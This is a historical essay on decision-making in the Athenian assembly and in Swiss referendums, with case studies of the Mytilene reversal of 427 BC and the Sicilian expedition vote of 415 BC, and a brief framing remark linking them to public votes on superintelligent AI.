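# The Athenian Assembly and Swiss Direct Democracy as Records of Popular Rule

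## How the Athenian assembly and the Swiss votes decide

Direct democracy is government in which citizens decide questions of public policy by vote instead of leaving them to elected representatives. The two longest and best-documented cases are Athens in the fifth and fourth centuries BC and Switzerland since the founding of its federal state in 1848. In Athens, several thousand citizens met on a hill and voted on war, treaties, money and festivals. Swiss citizens vote about four times a year, mostly by post, on constitutional amendments and some of the laws their parliament has passed. They are also the nearest precedents for a public deciding by vote what a superintelligent AI, a system far more capable than any human, should do.

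Historians know about the most disputed Athenian votes, those of 427, 415 and 406 BC, mainly from Thucydides and Xenophon, two Athenians who wrote about their own times and were not neutral observers of the democracy. Thucydides, a general, covered the war between Athens and Sparta down to 411 BC in his *History of the Peloponnesian War* (translated by Richard Crawley, 1914). Xenophon, a soldier and follower of Socrates, continued the account from there in his *Hellenica*.

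### The Athenian assembly

The fullest ancient description of the system is the *Constitution of Athens*, which Aristotle or one of his students wrote in the later fourth century BC. A man was a citizen if both his parents were of citizen birth. At eighteen he came before the members of his deme, his family's village or city district, who voted under oath on whether he was old enough and freeborn. If they ruled that he was not free, he could appeal to a court, and if he lost, the city sold him as a slave. Those accepted did two years of military training, so in practice they joined the assembly at about twenty.

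In Athens, women, slaves and resident foreigners had no vote. Gowder (2016), in *Isonomia*, estimates that there were perhaps 30,000 full citizens and substantially more non-citizens; there were probably more citizens before the war with Sparta. A citizen could also lose his place in the assembly. Blackwell (2003), in *Athenian Democracy*, lists grounds including owing a debt to the treasury, throwing away one's shield in battle, beating one's parents and squandering an inheritance.

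Only a minority of those entitled to attend the assembly ever came. It met on the Pnyx, a hill near the marketplace, and Hansen (1976), in *How Many Athenians Attended the Ecclesia?*, estimated attendance partly from the size of the site. The fifth-century auditorium covered about 2,400 square metres, so it held at most 6,000 men, at 0.4 square metres for each seated man. In the fourth century, certain acts, including grants of citizenship, required a ballot of at least 6,000 voters, and the Athenians made such grants often enough for Hansen to treat 6,000 as a normal attendance in that period. Saxonhouse (2013), in *Athenian Democracy*, takes this as a third or a quarter of the possible participants, but it is a fifth on Gowder's figure.

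The evidence for the fifth century, when the three disputed votes took place, is much thinner. Thucydides reports that envoys of the oligarchs who seized power in 411 BC told the fleet that no assembly had ever drawn 5,000, because of the war and service abroad. Hansen distrusts the number, since the envoys wanted their own narrow regime to look broad by comparison. In a comedy by Aristophanes, a farmer sits alone on the Pnyx at dawn while other citizens dodge the red-dyed rope that officials used to drive people from the marketplace to the meeting. In a later article, *The Athenian Ecclesia and the Assembly-Place on the Pnyx* (1982), Hansen concluded that fifth-century attendance had often fallen short, and that pay for attendance, introduced in the 390s BC, raised it so much that officials had to turn latecomers away. Some citizens also faced a journey of fifty or sixty miles to Athens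 and back, and Blackwell infers that meetings called at short notice consisted mainly of men who lived in or near the city.

The Council of 500 chose the assembly's business. Its members were citizens drawn by lot for one year, fifty from each of the ten tribes into which Athens divided its citizens. Each tribe's fifty served in turn as a presiding committee for a tenth of the year, thirty-five or thirty-six days. Every day the committee drew a new president by lot, and no man could hold that post twice. The committee drew up the agenda for both the Council and the assembly. It summoned the Council every working day and the assembly four times in each term, or forty times a year, under the fourth-century rules that Aristotle describes. The assembly could vote only on questions that the Council had already considered. A man who carried a motion in breach of this rule risked prosecution for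 making an unlawful proposal.

In the fifth century the fifty citizens who presided also put motions to the vote, so they could hold a question back or let it come up again. But they were ordinary citizens who held the role for a few weeks, so they had little authority over a determined crowd. Blackwell notes that the people occasionally overrode the officials running a meeting.

A meeting began with a sacrifice, a prayer and a curse on anyone who misled the assembly. The herald announced the Council's motion and asked, "Who wishes to speak?" Any citizen could come forward, whatever his birth or trade. In a dialogue by Plato, Socrates remarks that the Athenians shouted down anyone who was not a craftsman if he tried to advise them on building or ships, but would hear a smith, a shoemaker or a merchant on the government of the city. Those who spoke were usually trained orators, according to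 Cornell College's *Ariadne*, a teaching site on ancient Greece. A speaker with no military command or seat on the Council could set the policy of an empire if he persuaded the meeting. The word demagogue comes from this setting and literally means a leader of the people, though in hostile use it means a speaker who wins votes by flattering or inflaming them.

Citizens voted by raising their hands, first those in favour and then those against. Xenophon reports that the assembly once had to put off a decision because it was dusk and too dark to see the hands. Most earlier scholars assumed that tellers counted the hands, but Hansen (1977), in *How Did the Athenian Ecclesia Vote?*, argued that they cannot have done so. An ordinary fourth-century meeting had at least nine items on its agenda and, with amendments and elections, perhaps twenty-five votes. Counting 6,000 people at every vote would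 have taken five to ten hours in all, and meetings usually filled only part of a day. The presiding officials must have judged the majority by eye and repeated the vote when in doubt. This argument is indirect, but it is consistent with the surviving records. Exact totals survive for several jury verdicts, which were decided by ballot, but Hansen found no reliable total for a show of hands in the assembly.

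Nine items in part of a day also left little time for each, and the assembly's decision took effect at once. No second chamber reviewed it and no magistrate could veto it. Until 403 BC the assembly also made all the laws, so no higher law limited its votes as a modern constitution does. It could debate a motion, pass it and send off the order in a single day, as it did in 427 BC when it dispatched a warship with its sentence on the rebel city of Mytilene. The time to reverse, meaning the interval between a vote and the moment when its effects can no longer be undone, was then the length of the ship's voyage plus the time needed to carry out the captain's orders on arrival.

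Emergencies shortened the preparation too. In his speech *On the Crown*, Demosthenes recalls the evening in 339 BC when a messenger reported that the town of Elatea had fallen to Philip of Macedon. The presiding councillors left their supper and cleared the marketplace, and the assembly met the next morning.

### The Swiss votes

Hansen regarded Athens as the only important direct democracy on record and set the Swiss cantons aside because they are parts of a larger state. The Swiss federation combines representative government with popular votes at fixed points. Voters elect a two-chamber parliament, the Federal Assembly, which makes the laws and chooses the government, the seven-member Federal Council. Over the twentieth century, citizens forced a vote on only about 6% of legislative proposals, according to Swissinfo's *How Swiss direct democracy works*. Parliament and government made the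 rest of the law themselves, though always knowing that a vote might follow.

The rules stand in the federal constitution of the Swiss Confederation (1999), which keeps three instruments apart.

| Instrument | Subject of the vote | What brings it about | Majority needed | In use since |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory referendum | Constitutional amendments; joining a collective security organisation or a supranational community; emergency acts that lack a constitutional basis and run for more than a year | Automatic | Voters and cantons | 1848 |
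| Optional referendum | Acts of parliament and certain treaties | 50,000 signatures within 100 days of publication, or a request from eight cantons | Voters | 1874 |
| Popular initiative | A constitutional amendment of the citizens' own | 100,000 signatures within 18 months | Voters and cantons | 1891 |

A double majority is a majority of both voters and cantons, the 26 member states of the federation. Twenty cantons have one vote each and six have half a vote, so a proposal needs 12 of the 23 cantonal votes. Each canton's vote follows the result among its own voters. Small cantons therefore have more influence than their populations would give them, and the outcome can depend on whether a proposal is a constitutional amendment or an ordinary law. In 2013 an amendment on family policy won 54.3% of the popular vote but failed because most cantons opposed it. Paid maternity leave passed in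 2004 despite opposition from most cantons, because it was an ordinary law put to an optional referendum, which requires only a majority of voters.

A popular initiative is a slow process that begins when a committee of 7 to 27 voters registers a text with the Federal Chancellery, according to ch.ch, the official guide for citizens. The committee then collects signatures, which the communes check against the electoral register. At federal level, citizens can propose changes to the constitution but not ordinary laws. Parliament must declare an initiative invalid, in whole or in part, if it mixes unrelated subjects or breaks binding international law, such as the bans on torture and slavery. Otherwise, parliament debates it, recommends a yes or no vote, and may offer a counter-proposal.

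A direct counter-proposal is a rival constitutional article on the same ballot. Voters may accept both texts and mark which they prefer if both pass. An indirect counter-proposal is an ordinary law that takes effect if the committee withdraws its initiative or voters reject the initiative, unless a referendum defeats the law. The vote can come years after the committee hands in the signatures, and the government must announce the date at least four months ahead.

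Swiss voting differs greatly from voting on the Pnyx. About Switzerland's *The way to modern direct democracy in Switzerland* (2025) reports that more than 90% of voters cast their ballots by post or electronically, over several weeks. They vote in secret, and nobody can amend the question on the day. Turnout in recent decades has averaged a little over 40% (About Switzerland, *Direct Democracy*, 2023), so in Switzerland too a minority usually decides. All citizens over eighteen may vote unless they lack legal capacity. However, only men could vote at the federal level until 1971, and foreign residents still cannot.

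In the Swiss cantons of Glarus and Appenzell Innerrhoden, citizens still gather once a year in an open-air assembly, the Landsgemeinde, and vote by raising their hands. Hansen used these assemblies as a parallel for Athens, where officials also judged the majority by eye.

An ordinary Swiss act cannot take effect until the 100 days for collecting signatures have run out or the voters have approved it. But parliament can apply urgent legislation at once, with any popular vote coming later.

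### Impulsiveness, demagoguery and stability

Critics since antiquity have accused popular assemblies of being hasty and gullible, and have doubted that a state governed this way can last. Historians can test these charges against particular votes only if they define the terms fairly narrowly.

A decision was impulsive if the same voters soon regretted it. Cruelty does not prove impulsiveness, since people can be cruel after long thought. Failure does not prove it either. Good evidence of regret would be a second vote that undid the first, an attempt to call back an order, or a contemporary's report of remorse. Regret that arises before any new facts come in is the strongest evidence of impulsiveness, since regret after a defeat may mean only that a considered gamble was lost. In Athens the voters were not exactly the same from one meeting to the next, because attendance changed, and a close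 vote could depend on who attended. In Switzerland the evidence would be a repeat vote on the same subject or a campaign to repeal what the voters had accepted.

A vote was the work of a demagogue if deception or incitement won it. The Athenians plainly thought this possible, since they opened their meetings with a curse on deceivers. Aristotle wrote that the people, "misled by the demagogues", had made their most serious mistakes for the sake of their maritime empire, although he also held that large bodies are harder to corrupt than small ones. To show that a demagogue won a vote, one needs a false statement on which the voters relied, or an appeal to anger or fear that drove out argument, and some reason to think that the vote would otherwise have gone differently. A speaker's coarse manner or low birth is not evidence, though ancient writers often treated it as such. The voters' own later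 complaints are not conclusive either, because people who regret a vote have a motive to blame whoever proposed it. Swiss campaigns are easier to judge, since the posters, the official recommendations and the exact text of each proposal survive.

Stability can mean that policy is consistent or that the system survives, and a state can have one without the other. Consistency can be judged by how long decisions stood and how often voters reversed them, and survival by whether the institutions outlasted the voters' mistakes. Oligarchs overthrew the Athenian democracy in 411 and again in 404 BC. Both times the democrats soon recovered power, and after the second restoration they kept it until 322 BC. Gowder attributes both coups to extraordinary military losses and treats these as outside shocks. That is debatable, since one of the losses, in Sicily, followed from the assembly's own vote of 415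 BC.

Switzerland has had no such overthrow since 1848, but the authorities suspended voting rights during the Second World War, and a majority in parliament opposed restoring them afterwards. Citizens launched a popular initiative to bring them back, which passed in September 1949 with 50.7% of the vote.

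## The Mytilene vote of 427 BC and its reversal

In 427 BC the Athenian assembly voted to kill every adult man in the rebel city of Mytilene and to enslave the women and children. The next day it voted to spare most of them. Nearly everything known about the episode comes from chapters 36 to 50 of Thucydides' third book, usually called *The Mitylenian Debate*.

### The revolt and the two votes

By 428 BC most of Athens' allies had become tribute-paying subjects, but Mytilene, the leading city of Lesbos, an island off the coast of Asia Minor, still had its own fleet and government. That year it revolted and asked Sparta for help. Harris (2013), in *How to Address the Athenian Assembly*, attributes the revolt to the wealthier citizens, who ran the city. An Athenian force under the general Paches besieged it, and the fleet that Sparta sent came too late. Salaethus, a Spartan officer inside the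 walls, then gave heavy armour to the common people so that they could attack the besiegers. Once armed, they refused to take orders and told the rulers to share out the remaining grain, or they would make their own terms with Athens. The rulers surrendered on terms that let the Athenians do as they wished with the city but allowed the Mytilenians to send envoys to Athens to plead for it.

Paches sent Salaethus to Athens with the Mytilenians he thought responsible for the revolt. When they arrived, the Athenians killed Salaethus at once, although he offered to have the siege of Plataea, an allied town, lifted in return for his life. A chronology published by Ancient Ports Antiques puts the surrender in late June or early July and the debates in mid-August, so the Athenians had about six weeks to consider what to do with Mytilene. They still condemned the whole city "in the fury of the moment".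 They were angry that a privileged ally had revolted, and angrier still that a Spartan fleet had dared to cross the Aegean to support it, which they took as proof of a long-planned rebellion.

Cleon, whom Thucydides calls the most violent of the citizens and the most influential with the people, carried the motion. Diodotus, who is otherwise almost unknown, spoke strongly against the motion, so the assembly heard the case for mercy on the first day and rejected it. A warship left with the order for Paches.

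By the next day, though no news had arrived, many Athenians thought it cruel to destroy a whole city for what only some of its people had done. The Mytilenian envoys and their Athenian supporters noticed the change and asked the authorities to put the question again. The authorities agreed fairly readily because they saw that most citizens wanted to reconsider. The Council of 500 most likely began the process, according to Rubinstein's *Collective Guilt and Collective Punishment, Individual Responsibility, and Obedience to the Laws* (2026).

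The assembly met at once. Several people spoke, including Cleon and Diodotus. The show of hands was nearly equal, but Diodotus won. Rhodes (1981), in *Notes on Voting in Athens*, agrees with Hansen that officials probably made no exact count, so nobody would have known the exact margin.

The reversal is strong evidence of impulsiveness, since the Athenians regretted their decision before learning any new facts. But the second vote was nearly tied, so almost half of those present still wanted the killing after a night's sleep and a second debate. Thucydides gives no margin for the first vote, so a fairly small change in opinion or attendance may have saved the city.

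A second warship set out immediately, about a day and a night behind the first. Maguire's *Victualling a Trireme* gives the distance as about 340 kilometres and the usual passage as around three days. Crews normally went ashore each evening to eat and sleep. But the envoys supplied the second crew with barley, wine and oil and promised a large reward if the ship arrived in time, so the men ate at their oars and slept in turns while the others rowed. If the first ship took the usual three days, the second made the journey in about two.

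Thucydides says that the first crew rowed slowly because they found their errand horrible. He does not say how he knew this, and an ordinary voyage with nightly stops might have seemed slow compared with the second ship's. The first crew also had no reason to hurry, since nobody had promised them a reward for arriving early. They still arrived first, and Paches had just read the decree and was about to carry it out when the second ship came in. If the wind had turned against the second ship, the vote to spare Mytilene would probably have come too late.

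### The case for killing and the case for sparing

Cleon began by criticising the assembly itself, saying that a democracy could not rule an empire. Athenians lived together without fear or plotting, he said, and wrongly assumed that they could trust their allies in the same way. He called the empire a despotism whose subjects obeyed because Athens was strong, so it was dangerous to go back on a decision. He argued that a city did better with bad laws that it never changed than with good laws that had no authority, and that ordinary men who trusted the laws governed better than clever men who wanted to seem wiser than the laws.

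This argument has some force, because a penalty deters only if people expect the city to impose it, and allies who saw Athens relent once might count on its relenting again. But it suits standing rules, which people rely on when they make plans, better than a single order to kill. Nobody had yet relied on this order, and it could not be undone once carried out. Commentators have also wondered why Cleon spoke of laws, since the assembly had passed a decree about one city. Harris suggests that he meant the general rule that allies had no right to revolt, which Athens had already enforced against Naxos, Thasos and others.

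Cleon's listeners probably held mixed views about changing laws. Harris finds that praise for unchanging laws appealed to Athenians in general, but *Athenian Democracy and Legal Change* (Schwartzberg 2004) shows that they also saw the power to change their laws as characteristic of democracy and an advantage over Sparta.

Cleon next complained that citizens came to a debate as if to a show, took facts on hearsay, and judged a plan by the wit of the man who proposed it. He called them "very slaves to the pleasure of the ear". He also said that anyone who now argued for mercy must be vain about his eloquence or have taken a bribe. The complaint about audiences is plausible, since thousands of people sat listening to practised speakers. But Cleon was one of those speakers, and his remark about bribes would have discredited any opponent, whatever he argued.

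On Mytilene itself, Cleon said that justice and interest required the same thing. He called the revolt an unprovoked attack, because the city had been free and honoured, and said that the common people had joined in when they could have gone over to the Athenians. If Athens punished willing rebels no more severely than allies whom an enemy had forced to rebel, he argued, others would revolt on the slightest excuse, since success would bring freedom and failure would bring little harm. He urged the citizens to recall how they had felt when the danger was at its height, and complained that delay had blunted their anger.

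Cleon weakened his own case for deterrence by remarking that the fate of earlier rebels had taught the Mytilenians nothing. He could have argued that those punishments were too mild, but he named no harsher one that had worked.

Diodotus answered that haste and passion were the two things most opposed to good counsel. He saw nothing wrong in debating an important question more than once, because people can examine an uncertain future only by talking about it. Accusations of bribery, he said, frightened off honest advisers, until even a man with good advice had to lie to be believed. He also pointed out that Athenians punished the speaker who proposed a disastrous policy but never themselves for voting for it. He argued that they would judge more calmly if speakers and voters suffered equally.

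He then set aside the question of guilt, saying that the assembly was not a court and had to decide what would be useful to Athens. Cities had made more and more offences punishable by death, he argued, but people had gone on committing them because hope and desire were stronger than fear. Whole communities were even rasher, because freedom or empire was at stake and each man in a crowd overrated his own strength. *Terror e imperialismo*, a study of the revolt, describes this as the first argument in Western history that the death penalty does not deter.

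Diodotus also argued that the decree would make future revolts more expensive to suppress. A rebel city that could hope for terms would surrender while it had money to repay Athens' costs and to pay tribute later, but one that expected a massacre would hold out to the end. Athens would then pay for a long siege and capture a ruined city. He added that the common people in the allied cities were friendly to Athens. If Athens killed them along with the oligarchs, the leaders of the next revolt would have the people on their side from the start. He proposed that the Athenians calmly try the men Paches had sent and leave the rest alone.

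Luginbill (2006), in *The Thucydidean Element in the Speeches of the Mytilenaean Debate*, finds a contradiction in Diodotus's argument. If no example can restrain people, it is hard to see why other cities would learn from Mytilene that surrender was useless. Diodotus could answer that a city decides to revolt when its hopes are high and decides whether to surrender after they have gone, so a threat might affect the second decision but not the first.

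Diodotus's factual claims were weaker. He told the assembly that the people of Mytilene had taken no part in the revolt and had handed over the city willingly. In Thucydides' narrative, they marched out with everyone else against the Athenian camp early in the war and turned on their rulers only when food ran short. Cleon, however, overstated the people's responsibility. As Rubinstein points out, going over to the Athenians during the siege would have counted as treason or desertion in Mytilene, and most of the people were lightly armed and had no say in the city's policy.

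Scholars disagree about whether Diodotus argued honestly. The rhetorician Michael Leff considered both speeches deceptive, because Diodotus wanted mercy and hid this behind arguments about Athens' interest. *The Mytilene Debate* (2002) replies that Diodotus was answering the charge of softness, and that he gave his listeners reasons they could weigh. It concedes one awkward passage, in which Diodotus advised the Athenians to pretend that the common people were innocent even if they were guilty.

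Many commentators also say that Diodotus left out justice. Harris disagrees, since Diodotus did say that killing the people who had surrendered the city would wrong Athens' benefactors. In Harris's view, it was Cleon who broke the assembly's conventions, by speaking like a prosecutor in court. Rubinstein doubts this and cites an ancient handbook for speakers, the *Rhetoric to Alexander*, which recommends arguments from justice in debates on treaties and war. Her evidence is good, so Cleon's appeal to just punishment was probably normal. His effort to revive the previous day's anger stands out more.

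All of this assumes that the two men said something like what Thucydides wrote. He admitted that he could not reproduce speeches word for word, so he kept to their general sense and made the speakers say what he thought the occasion called for. Luginbill believes that the main arguments on both sides are genuine, but that Thucydides added the long passages on human nature, hope and fear. The same psychology appears throughout his *History*, both in the narrative and in the speeches of very different people, and an Athenian crowd is unlikely to have sat through so much of it. If Luginbill is right, the order of events is much safer evidence than the reasoning in the speeches. It is impossible to tell whether pity, the envoys' lobbying or the argument about deterrence decided the second vote.

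This also weakens the charge that a demagogue won the first vote. Thucydides seems to have disliked Cleon, whom some modern historians defend, but he attributes the anger to the Athenians in general and does not report what Cleon said on the first day. Nothing in his account suggests that Cleon deceived them or that they would have voted differently without him.

### Whether the assembly could lawfully vote again

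The Athenians had a word for putting a decided question to a second vote, as distinct from repeating a show of hands whose result was in doubt. Dover (1955), in *Anapsephisis in Fifth-Century Athens*, pointed out that the word occurs in an inscription as well as in Thucydides, so it was a recognised term of procedure. Because offences also have names, the word's existence does not show that the practice was lawful.

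In Thucydides' account of 427 BC, nobody objects to the second meeting on legal grounds. Cleon had every reason to call it unlawful, but he only called it foolish. Hansen (2010), in *The Concepts of Demos, Ekklesia, and Dikasterion in Classical Athens*, cites Mytilene as an attested case of one meeting cancelling an earlier meeting's decree. Evidence that a second vote could be illegal comes from 415 BC, when the general Nicias asked for one on the expedition to Sicily. Thucydides has him tell the presiding officer not to fear breaking the law when so many people would be behind him.

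Nicias' words suggest either a ban or a personal risk for the official who put the question. The Athenians may have introduced a rule between 427 BC and his speech, or the risk may already have existed in 427 BC and the officials may have accepted it because they could see what most citizens wanted. The Athenians sometimes protected a particular measure with a clause against changing it, but Thucydides mentions no such clause in the decree on Mytilene. Probably no general ban applied that year. Even so, the Mytilenians had no right of appeal, and their envoys depended on a few officials being willing to reopen the matter.

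### What the reversal left standing

The second vote did not save the men whom Paches had sent to Athens as the chief instigators of the revolt. The Athenians put them to death on another motion by Cleon, and Thucydides gives their number as rather more than a thousand. The German editor Steup thought this far too many to fit the earlier chapters, in which Paches sends the men who had taken refuge at the altars and some others. The Greeks could write numbers as letters, and Steup suggested that a copyist had misread the sign for thirty.

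Rubinstein notes that on one estimate Mytilene had about 5,000 adult male citizens, so a thousand would be a fifth of them. That is a high proportion for ringleaders, but it is easier to believe if the thousand included everyone wealthy enough to take part in the city's politics. Steup's figure is a conjecture, so a thousand remains the better-supported number, though it is not secure.

Diodotus had asked for a calm trial of the prisoners, but Thucydides does not say whether one took place. Rubinstein suggests that they may have had a single collective defence, or that the Athenians may have asked each man what he had done to help Athens during the revolt.

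The Athenians also pulled down Mytilene's walls and took its ships. They divided the land of Lesbos, except that of the loyal city of Methymna, into 3,000 lots, reserving 300 for the gods and assigning the rest to Athenian settlers. The Lesbians went on farming the land and paid the settlers two minas a year for each lot, or 90 talents in all. This partly supports Diodotus' argument that sparing most of the Mytileneans was in Athens' interest, since the people he had wanted to spare were now producing income for Athenians.

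Such killings remained acceptable in Athens after the regret of 427 BC. Lanni (2017), in *Collective Sanctions in Classical Athens*, argues that Athenians saw collective punishment mainly as a deterrent and found it less repugnant than modern people do. Rubinstein cites a conversation in which Xenophon's Socrates gets his companion to agree that a general who enslaves an unjust enemy city acts justly. The Athenians who changed their minds about Mytilene seem to have objected to punishing the innocent with the guilty, and they adopted no rule for later cases.

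In 423 BC Scione, a town in northern Greece, went over to Sparta. The assembly voted to kill its people, again on Cleon's proposal. The siege lasted until 421 BC, by which time Cleon had died in battle. The Athenians still killed all the adult men, enslaved the women and children and gave the land to the Plataeans, according to passages in Sententiae Antiquae's *Populist Politics and Savage Consensus*. The assembly could have withdrawn the sentence at any meeting for about two years, but Thucydides mentions no attempt to do so. Unlike Mytilene in 427 BC, Scione may have had no envoys in Athens or Athenian friends who could approach the officials.

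Melos, an island that had tried to stay out of the war, refused to submit to Athens in 416 BC, although its people must have known what had happened at Scione. After a siege, the Athenians killed the men they captured, enslaved the women and children, and later sent five hundred settlers. This counts against Cleon's theory of deterrence, though the Melians were defending their independence and had not broken an alliance. Xenophon reports that when the Athenians learned in 405 BC that they had lost their fleet, they lay awake that night for fear of suffering what they had done to Melos and Scione.

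## The vote for the Sicilian expedition, 415 BC

In the spring of 415 BC the Athenian assembly voted to send sixty ships to Sicily. Five days later it met again and voted for a much larger force, based on figures from a general who opposed the plan. By the autumn of 413 BC Athens had lost almost all of that force and a second one nearly as large. The main account is again by Thucydides, whom the Athenians had exiled in 424 BC. He did not hear the debate, and the men who described it to him may have already known how the expedition ended.

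### The two meetings

Athens had been formally at peace with Sparta since 421 BC. In the winter of 416–415 BC envoys arrived from Egesta, a city in western Sicily that was fighting its neighbour Selinus over marriages and disputed land. Syracuse, the strongest Greek city on the island, was helping Selinus. The Egestaeans warned that if Syracuse gained control of all Sicily it would one day help Sparta to destroy the Athenian empire, and they offered to pay for the war. The assembly sent its own envoys to check whether the money existed and how the fighting was going.

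These envoys came back in the spring with sixty talents of silver, a month's pay for sixty ships, and said that there was plenty more in Egesta's temples and treasury. Thucydides calls the report "as attractive as it was untrue". The assembly then voted to send sixty ships under three generals, Nicias, Alcibiades and Lamachus, two of whom disagreed about whether to go at all. The generals were to help Egesta, restore the city of Leontini, which Syracuse had emptied of its people, and settle everything else in Sicily as they thought best for Athens. Fragments of the decrees survive on stone. The translation in Attic Inscriptions Online's *Decrees relating to the Sicilian expedition* mentions the sixty ships and a decision on whether to choose one general or, apparently, several, so the voters seem to have considered a single commander before they chose three.

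The second meeting was supposed to deal only with equipping the ships. Nicias, a cautious general whom the assembly had appointed against his will, used it to reopen the question of whether to send them. He said that Athens would be leaving enemies behind and going to look for more. He argued that the peace with Sparta existed in name only and would collapse at the first serious defeat. Subjects of Athens in Thrace had been in revolt for years, and he thought it foolish to reach for a second empire before securing the first. Even if the Athenians conquered Sicily, he said, it was too distant and populous to hold easily. He did not fear a Syracusan empire, since one empire was unlikely to attack another. He ended by asking the presiding officer to take the vote again, although this may have been unlawful.

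Most of those who spoke next wanted to keep to the decision. The keenest was Alcibiades, a rich and ambitious younger man whom Nicias had just accused of wanting the command to pay for his racehorses. Alcibiades answered that the Sicilian cities had mixed populations with no loyalty to their homes, who would come over one by one if Athens made them good offers. The cities had fewer heavy infantry than they boasted, he said, and the native peoples who hated Syracuse would help Athens. The fleet would let the Athenians stay if they succeeded and leave if they failed. He also argued that an empire could not choose where to stop growing, because people who stopped ruling others risked being ruled themselves.

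Nicias saw that he was losing and tried to frighten the meeting with the scale of the expedition. He counted seven well-armed cities, besides two that he expected to join Athens. The seven had many cavalry and grew their own grain, and during the four winter months even a messenger would have trouble getting home. He said Athens would need a large army as well as a fleet, with archers, slingers, grain ships and bakers. It would also have to bring its own money, because he believed that most of what Egesta had promised did not exist. He hoped this would put the Athenians off or, if they insisted on going, at least let him sail in safety.

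The Athenians became keener than ever and thought that Nicias had given good advice and that the expedition would now be perfectly safe. One man told him to stop making excuses and say how large a force he needed. Nicias reluctantly said at least a hundred warships and five thousand heavy infantry, and the assembly gave the generals full powers to decide the size of the force. The figures below all come from Thucydides.

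| Stage | Warships | Heavy infantry |
|---|---|---|
| First vote, spring 415 BC | 60 | None mentioned |
| Nicias' estimate, five days later | At least 100 | At least 5,000 |
| Force that crossed to Sicily, summer 415 BC | 134 | 5,100 |
| Reinforcements, summer 413 BC | About 73 | Nearly 5,000 |

### What the voters did not know

On the way out, the generals sent three ships ahead to Egesta. These rejoined the fleet at Rhegium, in southern Italy, with the news that Egesta could produce only thirty talents. At the rate of the first payment, that was enough to pay the original sixty ships for a fortnight, or the hundred Athenian ships that actually sailed for nine days.

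According to Thucydides, the Egestaeans had tricked the Athenians into thinking they were rich. They took the Athenian envoys to a temple at Eryx and showed them bowls, ladles and incense burners, which looked valuable but were only silver. They also invited the ships' crews to dinner in private houses. They collected all the gold and silver cups in Egesta and borrowed more from nearby towns, and each host passed them off as his own. The sailors went home and talked about the riches they had seen. The assembly had been right to send inspectors, but it could have asked for several months' pay in advance instead of sending them to look at the money.

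False information therefore helped to win the first vote. It explains the second vote much less well, because Nicias had just told the meeting not to rely on Egesta's money, and the Athenians then voted for a force they would have to pay for themselves. Thucydides thought they wanted to conquer all of Sicily anyway and that helping their allies was a pretext.

Thucydides says that most Athenians did not know how large Sicily was or how many people lived there, or that they were taking on a war not much smaller than the one against Sparta and its allies. He adds that a merchant ship needed almost eight days to sail round the island. Nobody had deceived the Athenians about its size. The modern historian Donald Kagan doubted that they were so ignorant, according to TheCollector's *How Athens Lost the Peloponnesian War With the Sicilian Expedition*. Athens had sent fleets to Sicily in the 420s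 BC, so some voters had probably rowed there. Drokalos (2022), in *The Sicilian Expedition Reconsidered*, traces Athens' alliance with Egesta back to 458 BC and notes that Athens founded a colony at Thurii, in southern Italy, in 444 or 443 BC.

The Athenians would have learned roughly how big the island was from contacts of this kind, but not how many soldiers Syracuse could raise or how its citizens would behave under attack. Alcibiades was badly wrong on both points. Thucydides later remarks that the cities the Athenians attacked in Sicily were democracies like their own, with ships, cavalry and large populations. The Athenians usually won over enemy cities by offering the discontented a change of government, but this failed in Sicily.

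### The doubters who kept quiet

In his first speech, Nicias had already seen the danger of an open vote. Alcibiades had called supporters to sit with him, and Nicias asked the older men next to them not to vote for war just because they feared looking like cowards. Thucydides reports that by the end of the meeting, the few who disliked the plan did nothing because they feared they would seem unpatriotic if they raised their hands against it.

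The Assembly voted by show of hands, so every man's neighbours could see how he voted. A secret ballot would have removed that pressure, and the Athenians already used ballots in their courts. If the doubters really were few, it would probably not have changed the result. But Thucydides had no way of counting the men who had stayed silent, and after the disaster many people had a reason to say they had opposed the expedition all along.

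The opponents' silence may have harmed the debate more than it affected the vote count. Several people had spoken against the expedition earlier in the meeting. After Nicias gave his estimate, nobody in Thucydides' account asked whether a bigger force would be safer, and a man afraid to raise his hand against the expedition was unlikely to stand up and ask.

### From sixty ships to two hundred

Sending a larger force may lower the chance of defeat, but it also makes a defeat more damaging. If Athens doubled the number of ships, it had to halve the chance of losing them to keep the expected loss the same. Even that calculation understates the danger, because a city that can replace sixty ships may not be able to replace two hundred. The Strategy Bridge's *Prospect Theory and the Problem of Strategy* (2017) uses the vote as an example of leaders who think they are reducing risk when they commit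 more troops to a dangerous enterprise. It credits the historian Josiah Ober with connecting the episode to prospect theory, a psychological account of how people weigh uncertain gains and losses.

Nicias had warned that cavalry was one of the enemy's chief advantages, yet even with the additions the fleet carried only thirty horses. This was the generals' mistake, since the assembly had left the details to them.

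Kagan blamed Nicias for the scale of the loss. In a passage quoted in gwallter's *The Sicilian Expedition*, he judged that without Nicias' intervention Athens would still have sent an expedition in 415 BC, but that it could not have ended in disaster. TheCollector agrees that sixty ships was a normal number for such a mission and that Nicias turned a limited operation into a major risk. This is persuasive about the second meeting, though it holds Nicias responsible for a bluff that several thousand voters chose to call. "Could not" is also too strong. If a fleet of sixty ships had run into trouble at Syracuse, Athens might have sent another, as it did when the larger fleet was in trouble.

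By the winter of 414–413 BC a Spartan general, Gylippus, had reached Syracuse with troops, and the besieging Athenians were on the defensive. Nicias wrote home that his men were no longer a match for the enemy, and that Athens must either recall them or send a second force as large as the first, with a great deal of money. He also asked to be replaced because he had a kidney disease. He had offered the assembly a similar choice in 415 BC, but this time he did not advise it to give up the expedition.

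Thucydides records that the Athenians voted for the second force and kept Nicias in command. They sent the general Eurymedon at once with ten ships and 120 talents, and another general, Demosthenes (not the later orator), followed with most of the reinforcements. Meanwhile the Spartans fortified a base at Decelea, in Athenian territory.

Athens had a respectable argument for continuing the expedition. Nicias himself had said in 415 BC that the Sicilian Greeks would despise Athens at its first setback and join its enemies. But that argument becomes stronger each time a city sends more men, so a city can never use it to decide when to stop.

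### The generals and the voters at home

The assembly had also broken up the command it had chosen. Shortly before the fleet sailed, someone mutilated most of the Hermae, the square stone figures in doorways all over Athens. During the inquiry, informers accused Alcibiades of mocking the Mysteries, a secret religious rite, at parties in private houses. His rivals claimed he was behind both offences and was plotting to overthrow the democracy.

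Alcibiades asked for a trial before he left and warned that it was unwise to send out a general with such a charge unresolved. Thucydides says Alcibiades' enemies feared the army would take his side. They had other speakers propose that he sail at once and stand trial later, and the assembly agreed. Once the expedition had left, thousands of men who might have supported him were no longer in Athens to vote. The state ship *Salaminia* then went to Sicily to bring him home.

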